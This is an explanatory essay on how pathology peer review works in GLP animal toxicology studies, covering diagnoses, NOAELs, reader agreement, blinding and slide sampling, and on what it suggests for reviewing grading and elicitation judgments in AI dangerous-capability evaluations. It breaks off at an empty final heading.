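# Pathology peer review in toxicology, and what it offers the review of judgments in AI evaluations

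## Background: the toxicology study, the pathologist and the AI evaluation

Pathology peer review is a second reading of tissue slides from an animal safety study. The study pathologist first examines the animals' organs under a microscope and decides which are abnormal and whether the test substance is the cause. A peer-review pathologist then examines some of the same slides, along with the study pathologist's diagnoses and interpretations. Companies submit these studies to regulators as evidence that a drug, food additive or pesticide is safe, and conduct them under Good Laboratory Practice (GLP), the rules for planning, running, recording and reporting such work. The peer review is voluntary. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set out how laboratories should carry out and document it in *Pathology Peer Review in Nonclinical Toxicology Studies* (2021), where "nonclinical" means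 not done on people.

AI developers also rely on expert judgment when they test whether a model could, for example, help someone break into a computer network. Someone has to decide whether the model's output was good enough to count as a success, and whether the testers tried hard enough to get one. A second expert could review those decisions, as pathologists review one another's, but whether that would be useful depends on how toxicology studies and AI evaluations work.

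### From dosing to diagnosis

A 90-day study in rats is a common design for testing a substance that people might swallow repeatedly. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, publishes a standard method for it, *Test No. 408*, which calls for at least three dose levels and at least 20 animals in each group, ten of each sex. The smallest full study uses 80 rats, including a control group of 20 that are handled the same way but don't receive the substance.

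Before dosing starts, the sponsor (the company that commissions and pays for the study) approves a written protocol. *Good Laboratory Practice for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies* (2016), the US version of the GLP rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the protocol to state the doses, the measurements, the statistical methods and the steps against bias. The rats then receive the substance every day, through a tube into the stomach or in their food or water. Under the OECD method, technicians observe the animals daily, weigh them at least weekly, track how much they eat and drink, examine their eyes, and analyse their blood and urine.

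At the end of the study, the laboratory kills the animals and a technician opens each body for examination, a procedure called necropsy. The technician notes anything visibly wrong (the "gross findings"), weighs the main organs and takes tissue samples. The laboratory preserves the samples, usually in formalin, sets them in wax, cuts them into slices a few thousandths of a millimetre thick, then mounts the slices on glass and stains them. Careless preparation can produce differences that look like effects of the substance. *Best Practices Guideline* (Crissman, Goodman and colleagues, 2004), written for the Society of Toxicologic Pathology, therefore recommends taking samples from standard places in each organ and processing a proportionate mix of control and treated tissue each day. If a laboratory processed all the control tissue on one day and all the treated tissue on the next, it could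 not tell whether a difference between the groups came from the substance or from the preparation.

The study pathologist then reads the slides, a practice called histopathology. The pathologist also has earlier studies of the substance and each animal's blood results, organ weights and gross findings. As Crissman and colleagues recommend, the pathologist knows which dose each rat received, unlike a reader in a blinded medical trial. They argue that a pathologist who knows which animals are controls can learn what ordinary variation looks like in this batch of rats, and so catch subtle changes that a blinded reader might miss. Once the pathologist has found an apparent effect, a blinded second reading of the affected tissue can be used to check the diagnoses and grades.

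For each abnormality, the pathologist records a diagnosis and often a severity grade, typically minimal, mild, moderate, marked or severe. In long-term cancer studies, the pathologist also has to decide whether an overgrowth of cells is a tumour and, if so, whether it is benign or malignant. Tissue damage varies continuously, and Crissman and colleagues note in their guideline that lesions often fall on the borderline between two classes. One person normally reads the whole study so that the same standard applies to every animal. Even so, that person's criteria can shift unintentionally over weeks of work, which pathologists call diagnostic drift. Crissman and colleagues accept that no two pathologists would produce identical findings for every tissue, but they hold that any qualified pathologist who does the job properly should identify the same effects of treatment. This second claim is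 a professional expectation, and they give no measurements to support it.

### From diagnosis to a safe dose

An invented example shows how much can hang on a few slides. Suppose that these are the liver findings in male rats, ten to a group, for a single diagnosis, degeneration of liver cells:

| Daily dose (mg per kg of body weight) | No finding | Minimal | Mild | Moderate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
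| 0 (control) | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 800 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 |

The substance clearly caused damage at the top dose, where nine rats in ten have it, most of them more severely than the one affected control. The 200 mg group is harder to judge. Four rats have the finding, but three of them have it only at the grade also seen in an untreated animal. A statistical test can't settle the matter with so few animals. If the substance did nothing, and five of these twenty rats (the controls and the 200 mg group) were going to show the finding anyway, chance alone would put four or more of them in the treated group about 15% of the time. So the pathologist also checks whether the livers are heavier, whether blood tests show leaking liver enzymes, and whether the damage looks like a milder version of what happened at 800 mg.

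If the pathologist attributes the finding to the substance, the next question is whether it is harmful, because an effect of treatment need not be. Liver cells, for example, can swell simply because they are making more of the enzymes that break down a drug, and toxicologists often regard this as adaptation rather than harm. Toxicologists therefore use two terms. The no-observed-effect level is the highest tested dose without any effect of treatment, and the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL) is the highest tested dose without a harmful one.

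In the example, the NOAEL is 50 mg if the pathologist judges the 200 mg findings to be treatment-related and harmful, but 200 mg, four times higher, if the pathologist attributes them to ordinary variation. If a second reader examined the same slides and called two of the minimal cases normal, the 200 mg group would have two affected rats and the control group one, which would leave little evidence of an effect at that dose.

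According to FDA's *Part I*, the background page to the agency's laboratory inspection programme, FDA uses such studies to determine, among other things, the dose without adverse effects, the risks of going on to human trials and the level of use that it can approve. Companies and regulators commonly divide a NOAEL by a safety factor to set a dose or exposure for people, so an error in the NOAEL carries through to that dose or exposure.

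The pathologist's work ends in a signed report, which contains tables of diagnoses and a narrative explaining what the changes are, how they fit with the other results and at what dose they no longer appear. Crissman and colleagues do not consider tables alone an adequate evaluation, and they describe the report as the pathologist's "best judgment". The slides go into an archive with the other records, and somebody else can reread them for as long as they survive. In most cases, US rules require keeping the slides for at least two years after the product is approved or five years after the study is submitted, whichever is shorter.

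### Who answers for what

The sponsor is usually the maker of the substance. It may use its own laboratory or hire an outside one, called a contract laboratory. Under US law, the testing facility is whichever organisation doses the animals. The facility's management appoints a study director, who is responsible under the Code of Federal Regulations for the conduct of the whole study and for interpreting and reporting its results. The director signs the final report.

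The pathology report is partly outside the director's control. FDA treats it as the sole responsibility of the study pathologist, and even advises that the peer-review pathologist should not sign it. The pathology report and the signed reports of other contributing scientists go into the final report as separate documents.

A quality assurance unit, whose members must be independent of the people who run the study, monitors the work. They inspect the study in progress, check that any departure from the protocol was authorised, compare the final report with the raw data, and sign a statement giving the dates of their inspections. These are conformance checks, meaning they test whether the laboratory followed the prescribed procedure but not whether a diagnosis is right.

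The report finally goes to a regulator, which in the United States is FDA for drugs, food additives and medical devices, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for pesticides. The regulator's reviewers draw their own conclusions about safety from the report, and its inspectors visit laboratories. FDA will not consider a study in support of an application if the testing facility refuses an inspection, and it can disqualify a facility whose breaches of the rules are serious enough.

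### Where the GLP rules came from

Until the 1970s regulators largely trusted what laboratories reported. Then FDA began to inspect them. *Regulation of animal care and research*, an account of the final GLP regulations, reports that a limited series of inspections in 1975 found careless experiments, badly trained staff, missing data, and sponsors who had never verified the figures in their own reports. Congress gave FDA 600 new posts and $16 million to deal with the problem. FDA proposed the regulations in November 1976 and issued them in December 1978, and they took effect in June 1979 (FDA, 1984).

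The most notorious case to come to light in those years was that of Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, near Chicago. Rosner and Markowitz report in *“Ashamed” to Put His Name to It* (2023) that it had carried out about 22,000 toxicology studies, between 35% and 40% of all such tests in private American laboratories. (Both historians have served as expert witnesses in lawsuits against Monsanto, the laboratory's largest customer.) A former assistant toxicologist testified that his superior had made up body weights for periods when nobody had weighed the rats, and that dead animals had been left in their cages until their tissues were useless for pathology. In 1983 a federal court convicted three men of fraud, one of them a toxicology manager at Monsanto. EPA has said that it proposed its own GLP standards after learning of the allegations against the laboratory. The rules had also spread abroad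 by then. The OECD published its principles of GLP in 1981 as part of an agreement under which member countries accept safety data from one another's laboratories.

Rules with this history naturally focus on whether the work was done and whether the records are complete. McCarty, Borgert and Mihaich (2012), in *Information Quality in Regulatory Decision Making*, describe GLP as a quality control method for documenting how scientists conducted an experiment and what data they obtained. The US regulations, Part 58 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, were still in force in June 2026. They list twelve activities for which a laboratory must have written procedures, including histopathology but not peer review of the pathologist's diagnoses. Lynda Lanning, a toxicologic pathologist at FDA, confirmed on the agency's *Guidance Recap Podcast* that the GLP regulations neither require peer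 review nor mention it, and that before 2021 FDA had not told companies what it expected of one. The 2021 guidance makes nonbinding recommendations.

### The parts of an AI evaluation

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. Dangerous-capability evaluations are the kind that most resembles a toxicology study. In these, a developer or an outside group tries to find out whether a model could give real help with something like carrying out a cyberattack or making a biological weapon. The result can affect whether the developer releases the model, and with what safeguards.

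If the worry is cyberattacks, the evaluators start with a particular version of a model. The version matters because one trained to refuse dangerous requests may score low for that reason alone. They then choose a set of tasks, each with criteria for success. In one task, the model has to find a weakness in a practice server and read a hidden file.

A language model by itself only produces text, so the evaluators surround it with other software. They write a prompt, the instructions that the model receives. They supply tools, such as a command line that runs the model's commands. They also supply a program, often called a scaffold or harness, that passes the results back to the model so that it can choose its next step. Finally, they limit how many attempts the model gets at each task and how much computing it may use on each.

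Every run leaves a transcript, a step-by-step record of the prompts, the model's output, the commands and their results. A person or a program then grades the run using the transcript or the final answer. For the hidden file, a short program can compare the model's answer with the file's contents. Other tasks call for a written answer, such as advice on why a laboratory procedure keeps failing, which a human expert or a second AI model scores against a list of criteria.

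The evaluators then add up the grades and draw a conclusion. To get from a result such as "The model solved 12 of 40 tasks" to a claim about a dangerous capability, such as "The model would not be of substantial help to an unskilled attacker", they need an argument about what the tasks represent and how hard they tried to get the model to solve them. The transcript corresponds to the slide in the animal study, the grade to the diagnosis, and the claim about the capability to the NOAEL. This comparison is an inference from how the two kinds of test work; FDA's guidance concerns only animal studies.

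Two of the judgments in such an evaluation could be checked by a second reader, as a pathologist's findings are. One is grading, which means deciding whether, or how well, an output meets the task's criteria. The other is whether elicitation was sufficient. Elicitation is the effort to make the system show the most it can do, through prompts, tools, repeated attempts, computing budget or further training. A low score can count as evidence that a model lacks an ability only if someone has judged this effort sufficient.

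## Why following the protocol does not make a diagnosis right

The records of a toxicology study can be wrong in different ways. A rat's body weight is a measurement, and anyone who doubts it can check the balance with a known weight. Placing a kidney in formalin is a procedural step, which the technician either did at the stated time or didn't. A diagnosis is an interpretive judgment, in which a trained person compares what they see with criteria that leave room for discretion and decides which category fits best. Two competent people can follow the same instructions and reach different answers, and they can't use an instrument to determine who is right.

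Crissman and colleagues call histopathology "largely descriptive and interpretive" because a slide is a flat image of a three-dimensional structure at one moment. The pathologist can't watch a lesion develop or see what it would have become.

### What an auditor can check on one slide

Suppose a slide from a two-year cancer study holds a section of rat 47's kidney, and one of the kidney's tiny tubes contains more cells than it should. The study pathologist records hyperplasia, an excess of cells that isn't a tumour. Another pathologist might call the same growth an adenoma, a benign tumour, which would add one to that dose group's tumour count.

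A quality assurance auditor can check that the number on the slide matches the wax block and the animal's records, that the technicians followed the written procedure, and that the pathologist signed and dated the entry. The auditor can also confirm that the hyperplasia in rat 47's record appears as hyperplasia in the summary table. A slide could pass all of these checks even if the growth on it is an adenoma. To choose between the two diagnoses, someone has to examine the slide under a microscope, consider how large the growth is and whether it still follows the shape of the tube, and know from experience what those features usually mean.

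The US government's programme for testing chemicals in animals audits its pathology materials separately from reviewing the diagnoses. In the process that the National Toxicology Program (2013) described, the audit covered 10% of the slides, wax blocks and preserved tissues, and checked identification, documentation, physical quality and adherence to specifications. A second pathologist reviewed the diagnoses in a different step. The National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences (NIEHS), which houses the programme, makes the same division in its training module, *Peer Review in Toxicologic Pathology*.

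The same limit applies to GLP as a whole. Schmidt (2012) writes in *Judging the Data* that, according to the review by McCarty and colleagues, GLP standards don't address broad issues of scientific validity.

The form of a pathology report also makes the auditor's job harder. Holland (2011), in *Reporting of Toxicologic Histopathology*, observed that a diagnostic report rests on the authority of the person who issues it, so it puts less emphasis on the data and analysis behind the diagnosis. He recommended that toxicology reports become more like experimental reports, which get their authority from the integrity of the data and an objective analysis. An auditor can trace a diagnosis of hyperplasia in rat 47 through the records, but can't check the reasoning behind it if the pathologist never wrote it down.

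### How a careful pathologist can be wrong

A laboratory can take every section that its protocol requires and still miss an effect, because sections are so thin that most of the organ never reaches a slide. If a growth 1 mm across lies somewhere in an organ 10 mm thick, a single cut has roughly a one-in-ten chance of passing through it, and three well-spaced cuts have about three in ten. *Revised guides for organ sampling and trimming in rats and mice* states that the chance of detecting a lesion depends mainly on how much tissue the pathologist examines, and that study guidelines usually don't specify which part of an organ to examine. *Conflicting Views on Chemical Carcinogenesis Arising from the Design and Evaluation* describes a case in which a significant increase in benign kidney tumours appeared in male rats exposed to the chemical benzophenone after pathologists examined extra sections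 from control and treated animals.

A pathologist can also overlook a lesion that is on the slide, or see it and decide it is too slight to record. Untreated rats have small irregularities in most organs, so every pathologist needs a threshold below which a variation counts as normal. If the threshold is high, an increase in a common minor lesion may not appear in the tables. In the invented liver study above, the second reader, who called two minimal cases normal, was using a higher threshold than the first.

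Inconsistent terms cause a different kind of error. If six treated rats have the same liver change, and the pathologist calls it "vacuolation" in three and "fatty change" in the other three, the summary table will show two weak findings instead of one stronger one. Severity grades are even less consistent. Some laboratories base them on the percentage of the organ affected and others on a general impression, and a pathologist may grade the same lesion lower in a two-year study than in a short one. Harsh grading does little harm to the comparison between groups, as long as it is equally harsh for all of them.

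Diagnostic drift is a change in a pathologist's standards during a study. Suppose a pathologist reads the controls in the first week and the top-dose group in the fourth, and by then has begun to record faint changes that earlier seemed too minor to mention. If three of the ten rats in each group have such changes, the table will show none in the controls and three at the top dose. Drift in the other direction could hide a real effect. Crissman and colleagues require a pathologist who becomes aware of drift to re-evaluate the tissues involved, but someone whose standards have moved gradually may not notice. NIEHS therefore lists detecting drift as one of the reasons for peer review, since a second pathologist reviews the material in less time. An audit wouldn't detect drift, because each entry would still match the tables.

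### How often pathologists agree

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of slides on which two readers give the same diagnosis. It can flatter them, because two people who assigned diagnoses at random would still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Here is an invented case in which two pathologists independently read the same 20 kidney growths:

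| | Second reader: hyperplasia | Second reader: adenoma | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader: hyperplasia | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| First reader: adenoma | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 12 | 8 | 20 |

The two readers agree on 14 of the 20 slides, so observed agreement is 0.70. The first reader calls 50% of the slides hyperplasia and the second calls 60%, so by chance they would both choose hyperplasia 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 of the time and both choose adenoma 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 0.50, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40.

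When a diagnosis is rare, as tumours often are, kappa can depend heavily on a single slide. Suppose that each reader finds only one adenoma among the 20 growths, but on different slides. They agree on 90% of the slides, while chance agreement is 90.5%, so kappa is about −0.05. That seems fair, since they never agreed on a tumour, but if they had picked the same slide, kappa would have been 1.

Published kappas from regulated toxicity studies seem to be scarce, and the nearest figures come from small research projects and other branches of pathology. In *Intravenous Lipid Emulsion Attenuates Hepatic, Renal, Cerebral and Testicular Histopathological Injury*, a study of rats given an overdose of the antipsychotic drug haloperidol, a second pathologist independently rescored 12 of the animals on 17 features without knowing which treatment they had received. The two pathologists gave the same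 grade in 194 of 203 pairs of scores (95.6%) and never differed by more than one grade. The median weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.893.

Those figures need some discounting. On four of the seventeen features, both readers gave all 12 animals the same grade. Those four features account for 48 of the 203 pairs, and kappa cannot be calculated for them. For inflammation of the lung, 11 of the 12 animals scored zero, and one disagreement by a single grade lowered kappa to 0.625.

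Agreement was lower in *Enteroendocrine Cell Formation Is an Early Event in Pancreatic Tumorigenesis*, whose scale is closer to the problem of rat 47 because it runs from early abnormal changes to invasive cancer. A second pathologist rescored 114 regions of mouse pancreas without seeing the first pathologist's grades. They agreed on 72%, again never differing by more than one step, and kappa was 0.633, which implies that they would have agreed on about 24% by chance alone. The paper cites earlier studies of the same type of lesion that found kappas between 0.13 and 0.43.

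Agreement also varies from lesion to lesion. In *Histopathological investigation of complex gill disease in sea farmed Atlantic salmon*, three pathologists scored the same gills, and the researchers calculated an intraclass correlation, another measure on which 1 means perfect agreement. It was 0.89 for swollen, degenerating cells containing pigment and 0.46 for the death of cells beneath the gill surface. Both estimates were imprecise, and the second could plausibly lie between 0.02 and 0.73. Even so, an average over all lesions would hide the difference between features that pathologists recognise easily and those they don't.

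There is also no fixed standard for what counts as good agreement. The haloperidol study labels a kappa of 0.61 or higher as at least "substantial". *Diagnosing Nodular Regenerative Hyperplasia of the Liver*, which found low agreement among pathologists diagnosing a liver condition in people, uses "fair to good" for everything from 0.4 to 0.75. The two scales would give the mouse pancreas result different labels.

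None of these studies tests the claim by Crissman and colleagues that any qualified pathologist should find the same effects of treatment. The studies measured agreement on individual lesions, and two pathologists who differ by one grade on a quarter of the slides might still agree that the top dose damaged the liver. Such differences matter more at lower doses, where the NOAEL may depend on two or three minimal lesions. High agreement wouldn't prove the diagnoses right, since two readers with the same training can make the same mistake.

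### A shared vocabulary

Toxicologic pathologists have tried to reduce some of this variation by agreeing on names for lesions. The largest effort is the International Harmonization of Nomenclature and Diagnostic Criteria for Lesions in Rats and Mice, known as INHAND. The American and European societies of toxicologic pathology began it in 2005 with a European group that ran a database of animal tumours, and the British and Japanese societies joined in 2006. For each organ, a working group of specialists drafts the terms and criteria, and members of all the societies can comment before the group publishes the final version in a journal and on a shared website. Each entry gives a lesion's preferred name, lists older synonyms and explains how to tell the lesion from others that look similar.

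INHAND also advises pathologists to describe what they see before naming a disease. If a drug makes rats grow extra bone, for example, the tables should record an increase in bone. "Osteopetrosis" would be misleading because it names a disease with a particular genetic cause. The pathologist can discuss the likely mechanism in the report's narrative. Pictures also help. *NTP Nonneoplastic Lesion Atlas* (Schmidt, 2014) described an online collection from the National Toxicology Program that pairs images of non-cancerous lesions with diagnostic guidance.

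A common vocabulary lets two pathologists tell whether they disagree about a lesion or only about its name, but they still have to decide whether the growth in rat 47 meets the criteria for an adenoma. INHAND's contributors thought a universal severity scale would be difficult to achieve because grading has to suit different organs and studies. They would accept a one-grade difference between two readers if the study pathologist had graded consistently throughout. Where severity is critical to the interpretation, Crissman and colleagues ask that the report describe what each grade meant in that study, perhaps with photographs. A second reader can then apply the study pathologist's own scale.

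### Whether the pathologist should know the dose

Pathologists have argued for decades about whether the first reading should be informed, as Crissman and colleagues recommend, or blinded. Most experimental scientists would expect it to be blinded. *Reporting animal research*, which explains the ARRIVE guidelines for describing animal experiments, warns that researchers often expect a particular result and can unintentionally interpret the data to fit. It cites systematic reviews in which a lack of safeguards such as randomisation and blinding inflated effects by as much as 30% to 45%.

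Trials in people provide similar evidence. *Assessing risk of bias judgments for blinding of outcome assessors* cites a review by Hróbjartsson and colleagues of subjective outcomes with only two possible values. In that review, assessors who knew which treatment patients had received exaggerated the odds ratio, a measure of how strongly the treatment changed the outcome, by 36% on average. The paper also lists recognising patterns in images as a task where this bias could be particularly important, and reading slides is such a task.

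In 2011 the European Food Safety Authority proposed masked reading for general toxicology studies in a draft guidance document. Neef, Nikula and colleagues (2012) objected in *Regulatory forum opinion piece* for two main reasons. They argued, much as Crissman and colleagues did, that a pathologist doesn't yet know what the effects of a new substance look like, so hiding the groups would make them much harder to find. They also argued that knowing the dose biases the pathologist towards finding a hazard, and that if a safety study errs, it should err in that direction.

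The National Toxicology Program took the same position in a 2019 statement by Sills and colleagues. According to NIEHS's *Global Toxicologic Pathology Training Program*, the statement supports an informed approach in both toxicity and cancer studies, alongside a rigorous peer-review process.

The first of Neef and colleagues' arguments is the stronger one, but it may not require the pathologist to know every animal's group. *A qualitative study of the barriers to using blinding* describes laboratories using flow cytometry, a technique for measuring cells, where researchers had needed to know which samples were controls to set up their analysis. They now use a standard pooled sample instead. Similarly, a pathologist could study a few labelled control slides to learn what is normal and then read the others masked. However, tissue is harder to standardise than a pooled sample, and each control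 used this way would leave one fewer for the masked comparison.

The argument about the direction of bias fits the ARRIVE evidence, since exaggerating the effect of a toxic substance usually means exaggerating harm. It is less convincing near the NOAEL. Knowing that a rat received a low dose may lead a pathologist to dismiss a borderline lesion as ordinary variation, and a pathologist who works for the maker of the substance has some incentive to do so. It is unclear how often this happens, and *Reporting animal research* acknowledges that there is little direct evidence from animal studies on the effect of blinding.

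Toxicologic pathologists follow the informed reading with a masked one where they think it would help. *Scientific and Regulatory Policy Committee Best Practices* (Bolon, Francke and colleagues, 2022) keeps this sequence as the Society of Toxicologic Pathology's recommendation and lists establishing the NOAEL as one use for the second reading. In the liver study, a colleague could shuffle the control and 200 mg slides and replace their labels with codes. The pathologist would then grade all 20 again before learning which were which. If the excess at 200 mg disappeared, the original finding may have come from expectation or drift.

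The masked reading can only test what the informed reading picked out, so the procedure is better at removing false findings than at recovering missed ones. If the pathologist missed a change in the kidney the first time, nobody will think to shuffle the kidney slides for a masked reading.

The masked re-reading may also go unrecorded. Bolon, Caverly Rae and colleagues (2020), in *Opinion on Current Use of Non-Blinded Versus Blinded Histopathologic Evaluation*, surveyed 107 people at 83 institutions that together employed 589 toxicologic pathologists. They found that the re-reading is usually informal and at the study pathologist's discretion. Laboratories document it only when they formally code the slide labels, and then only in a simple statement that omits the detailed method. A reader of the final report often can't tell whether the pathologist rechecked a decisive lesion without knowing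 the dose, or whether any grades changed as a result.

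## How a pathology peer review is carried out

A peer reviewer checks the study pathologist's findings, as in a masked re-reading, but also looks for what the study pathologist missed. Crissman and colleagues give the review four aims: to check that the study pathologist has named lesions accurately and consistently, to look for undiagnosed effects of treatment, to test the NOAEL by reviewing all the target organs (those the substance affects), and to check that the written interpretation fits the data. They don't expect the reviewer to confirm every finding. If a minor lesion is equally common in treated and control rats, a debatable name for it won't change the conclusion about the substance.

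Most reviews of company studies are contemporaneous, meaning they take place before the study pathologist signs the pathology report. A retrospective review takes place after the signature, usually to answer a specific question, and any change then requires an amendment to the report. Pathologists also consult each other informally, and NIEHS gives the example of walking down the hall to ask a colleague about a slide. Nobody documents these conversations, and FDA's guidance doesn't cover them.

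The GLP rules don't require a formal peer review, but OECD's *Guidance on the GLP Requirements for Peer Review of Histopathology* (2014) notes that most authorities expect some level of it. *Recommendations for pathology peer review* (Morton, Sellers and colleagues, 2010), which gives the toxicologic pathology societies' own advice, calls for a peer review whenever important risk assessments or business decisions rest on a study. When several pathologists have divided the slides of one study between them, Crissman and colleagues consider it essential that a single reviewer then checks that they all applied the same standards.

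### A sponsor's review, step by step

Suppose a contract laboratory ran the invented 80-rat liver study, and the sponsor wants its own pathologist to review the results before the study pathologist signs. The study director first writes the review into the protocol or an amendment. The OECD wants the plan to be specific enough for someone to reconstruct later how the reviewer chose the tissues, but flexible enough to allow for unexpected findings.

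The study pathologist reads all the slides and drafts the tables of diagnoses. The FDA recommends that the pathologist also write a narrative before the review begins, to record what they concluded without a second opinion. In the draft for this study, the pathologist attributes the liver degeneration at 200 mg and 800 mg to the substance and puts the NOAEL at 50 mg.

The reviewer then prepares. NIEHS recommends giving the reviewer all the relevant data that the study pathologist had, including body and organ weights, blood results and earlier findings on the same compound. Hailey (2014), in *The Role of the Peer Review Pathologist in Good Laboratory Practices Studies*, advises reviewers to check these data before the review starts for possible effects that the draft doesn't mention. For example, if the treated rats had heavier kidneys than the controls but the draft reported nothing in the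 kidney, the reviewer would have a reason to look at the kidney slides.

Next comes the choice of slides, which Morton and colleagues leave to the reviewer. NIEHS suggests reviewing four groups of material:

- all the target organs that the study pathologist identified
- all tissues from animals that died before the end of the study, so that the two pathologists can agree on the cause of death
- all tumours, benign and malignant
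- a random share of the other control and dosed animals, in case the study pathologist overlooked an effect.

In the liver study, the reviewer might read the slides from all 80 livers, plus those of every other tissue from two control rats and two top-dose rats of each sex. The reviewer should also have access to the rest of the slides. *Discussion on GLP process and key points in the histopathology peer review* (Huo, Yang and colleagues, 2019) adds that the reviewer can ask for new slides from the preserved tissue.

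The reviewer normally knows the study pathologist's diagnoses, according to Huo and colleagues at China's National Center for Safety Evaluation of Drugs. This makes it easier to notice when the study pathologist has graded similar lesions differently, but the reviewer may also accept a borderline diagnosis that they wouldn't have made themselves. A reviewer's rate of agreement with the study pathologist therefore can't be compared with the rate of agreement between two pathologists who read the slides independently.

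The reviewer marks the disagreements and discusses them with the study pathologist. They might disagree about a missed lesion, the name of a lesion, or whether to combine several diagnoses into one. They may meet at the laboratory or look at scanned slides together online, which became much more common during the COVID-19 pandemic. Hailey suggests that they can discuss every discrepancy to learn from each other, but should concentrate on those that affect the study's interpretation. According to NIEHS, they should end with general agreement on the target organs, the diagnoses of treatment-related findings, and the dose groups in which those findings occur.

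Suppose the reviewer, like the second reader in the original example, calls two of the minimal cases at 200 mg normal. The study pathologist doesn't have to agree, because they alone are responsible for the pathology report. If they do accept the higher threshold, they have to apply it to the other groups too. Removing two cases from the 200 mg group without re-examining the minimal case in the controls would bias the comparison. If the control case still counts as minimal after re-examination, the study pathologist may raise the NOAEL, the dose that the study supports as safe, to 200 mg.

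Once the differences are settled, the study pathologist changes the data where necessary and signs the pathology report. In the procedure Morton and colleagues describe, the study pathologist starts the audit trail, the record of changes to diagnoses, only after making all the changes that result from the review. The peer-review pathologist signs a separate peer-review statement, and FDA allows them to do so before or after the study pathologist signs the report.

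Huo and colleagues write that most reviews end without significant differences and that laboratories seldom need outside experts to resolve them, but they give no figures. Even if they are right, a high rate of final agreement is hard to interpret because the discussion is meant to produce agreement. It would be more informative to know how many diagnoses changed during review and how many of those changes affected a NOAEL.

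### What a sample of slides can catch

Reviewers sample slides because a full second reading would take a long time. The National Toxicology Program (NTP, 2013) estimated in a proposal for new review contracts that a two-year study in rats and mice involves at least 800 animals and about 12,000 slides. At a minute per slide, a second pathologist would need 200 hours to look at them all.

NIEHS sets no percentage for the random share and asks only that the number of animals be scientifically justified. *"Qualitative" Quality Assurance Pathology in 90-Day Toxicity and 2-Year Carcinogenicity Studies* (Yoshitomi, 1995) reported that the National Toxicology Program used 10% of the control and high-dose animals in the 1990s. A cancer study usually has 50 animals of each sex in a dose group, so 10% is five of each sex per group.

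Suppose that the study pathologist has missed a lesion that affects five of the 50 high-dose males, in an organ that nobody has identified as a target. The reviewer picks five of the 50 at random. The chance that the first is unaffected is 45/50. If it is, 44 of the remaining 49 are unaffected, and so on, which makes the chance of picking no affected animal:

(45/50) × (44/49) × (43/48) × (42/47) × (41/46) ≈ 0.58

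The sample therefore includes at least one affected animal about 42% of the time. If the reviewer picks ten animals instead, the chance rises to about 69%. It takes 22 animals, nearly half the group, to reach 95%. The same calculation gives the chances for rarer and commoner lesions:

| Animals with the missed lesion, out of 50 | Chance that a sample of 5 includes one | Sample of 10 | Sample of 25 |
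|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| 3 | 28% | 50% | 88% |
| 5 | 42% | 69% | 97% |
| 10 | 69% | 92% | More than 99% |

These are the chances that the reviewer examines an affected animal, but the reviewer must also recognise the lesion. That is easy enough if it's a rare tumour. If it looks like something that old rats often have anyway, a single case in a sample of five may not arouse suspicion. Two or more cases would look more like a pattern, but the chance of seeing at least two of the five affected animals is only about 7% in a sample of five and 26% in a sample of ten.

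However, a reviewer who becomes suspicious after seeing one case can ask to see that organ from every animal, which is a good reason to give the reviewer access to all the slides. The sample can therefore be useful even though it is far too small to measure how common a lesion is. Reviewers can also improve on the odds in the table by following up clues, such as a change in organ weight.

A reviewer who follows the NIEHS list is much more likely to catch a tumour that the study pathologist diagnosed wrongly than one that the pathologist missed. NIEHS's *Pathology Data Interpretation of Carcinogenicity Studies at the Division of Translational Toxicology* includes a case where a few tumours mattered. In a study of molybdenum trioxide, lung tumours were found in 0, 1, 1 and 4 out of 50 male rats, from the controls up to the highest dose. The programme called this "equivocal evidence" that the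 chemical causes cancer. If the study pathologist had recorded the four high-dose tumours in error, a reviewer who checked every recorded tumour would have seen all four. If the pathologist had missed all four, and nothing else had drawn attention to the lungs, a random sample of five high-dose males would have included at least one affected rat only about 35% of the time.

The second reading can also leave out borderline growths. The study pathologist called the growth in rat 47's kidney hyperplasia, so it isn't on the list of tumours. A reviewer would see it only if the kidney was a target organ, the rat died early or came up in the random sample, or the reviewer had another reason to ask for the slide. A careful reviewer might ask for all the hyperplasias in an organ where a few extra tumours would change the conclusion.

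When a sponsor reports that its reviewer agreed with the study pathologist, the reader can be fairly confident that two pathologists saw the main effects in the target organs. The agreement is much weaker evidence that the other organs were unaffected.

### Why sponsors supply the reviewer

A review is internal if both pathologists work for the same organisation and external if they don't. NIEHS notes that internal reviewers share the study pathologist's terms and methods, but may also make the same assumptions and appear biased. External reviewers reduce those problems but are likely to know less about the compound.

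A sponsor's pathologist who reviews a contract laboratory's study doesn't fit this contrast well. The reviewer is external to the laboratory, but probably knows the compound better than anyone there, and works for the company that hopes to sell it.

The FDA says it can help if a reviewer understands how the substance acts and knows what it did at other doses or in other species. The OECD acknowledges that a sponsor may require a particular reviewer for their expertise in the relevant field or their experience with the substance's effects. It adds that using the same reviewer across studies of the same substance keeps terms and interpretations consistent.

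Consistency matters because a company may test a drug in rats for a month at one laboratory, in rats for three months at another, and in dogs at a third. If the study pathologists use different names for the same liver change, a regulator might think the drug has two effects. A reviewer who has seen slides from all the studies can catch the discrepancy.

Hailey, writing from a sponsor's perspective, also notes that the sponsor's reviewer is often the first to answer regulators' questions about the pathology. He argues that the reviewer should therefore review the study thoroughly enough to be completely confident in the data and the interpretation. He would ideally have the reviewer take part from the study's design until the final report is complete.

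This gives the sponsor's reviewer a strong reason to find errors that a regulator might later notice, but less reason to look for a harmful effect that nobody else is likely to see. Long involvement with a compound can also make a reviewer too sure of an earlier interpretation. Someone who decided in the one-month study that swollen liver cells were a harmless adaptation may bring that view to the three-month study, where the damage could be worse. OECD argues for consistency without addressing this risk. A company could reduce it by having an outside pathologist review the studies that matter most for setting the safe dose, though that pathologist would be less familiar with the compound.

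### When the two pathologists can't agree

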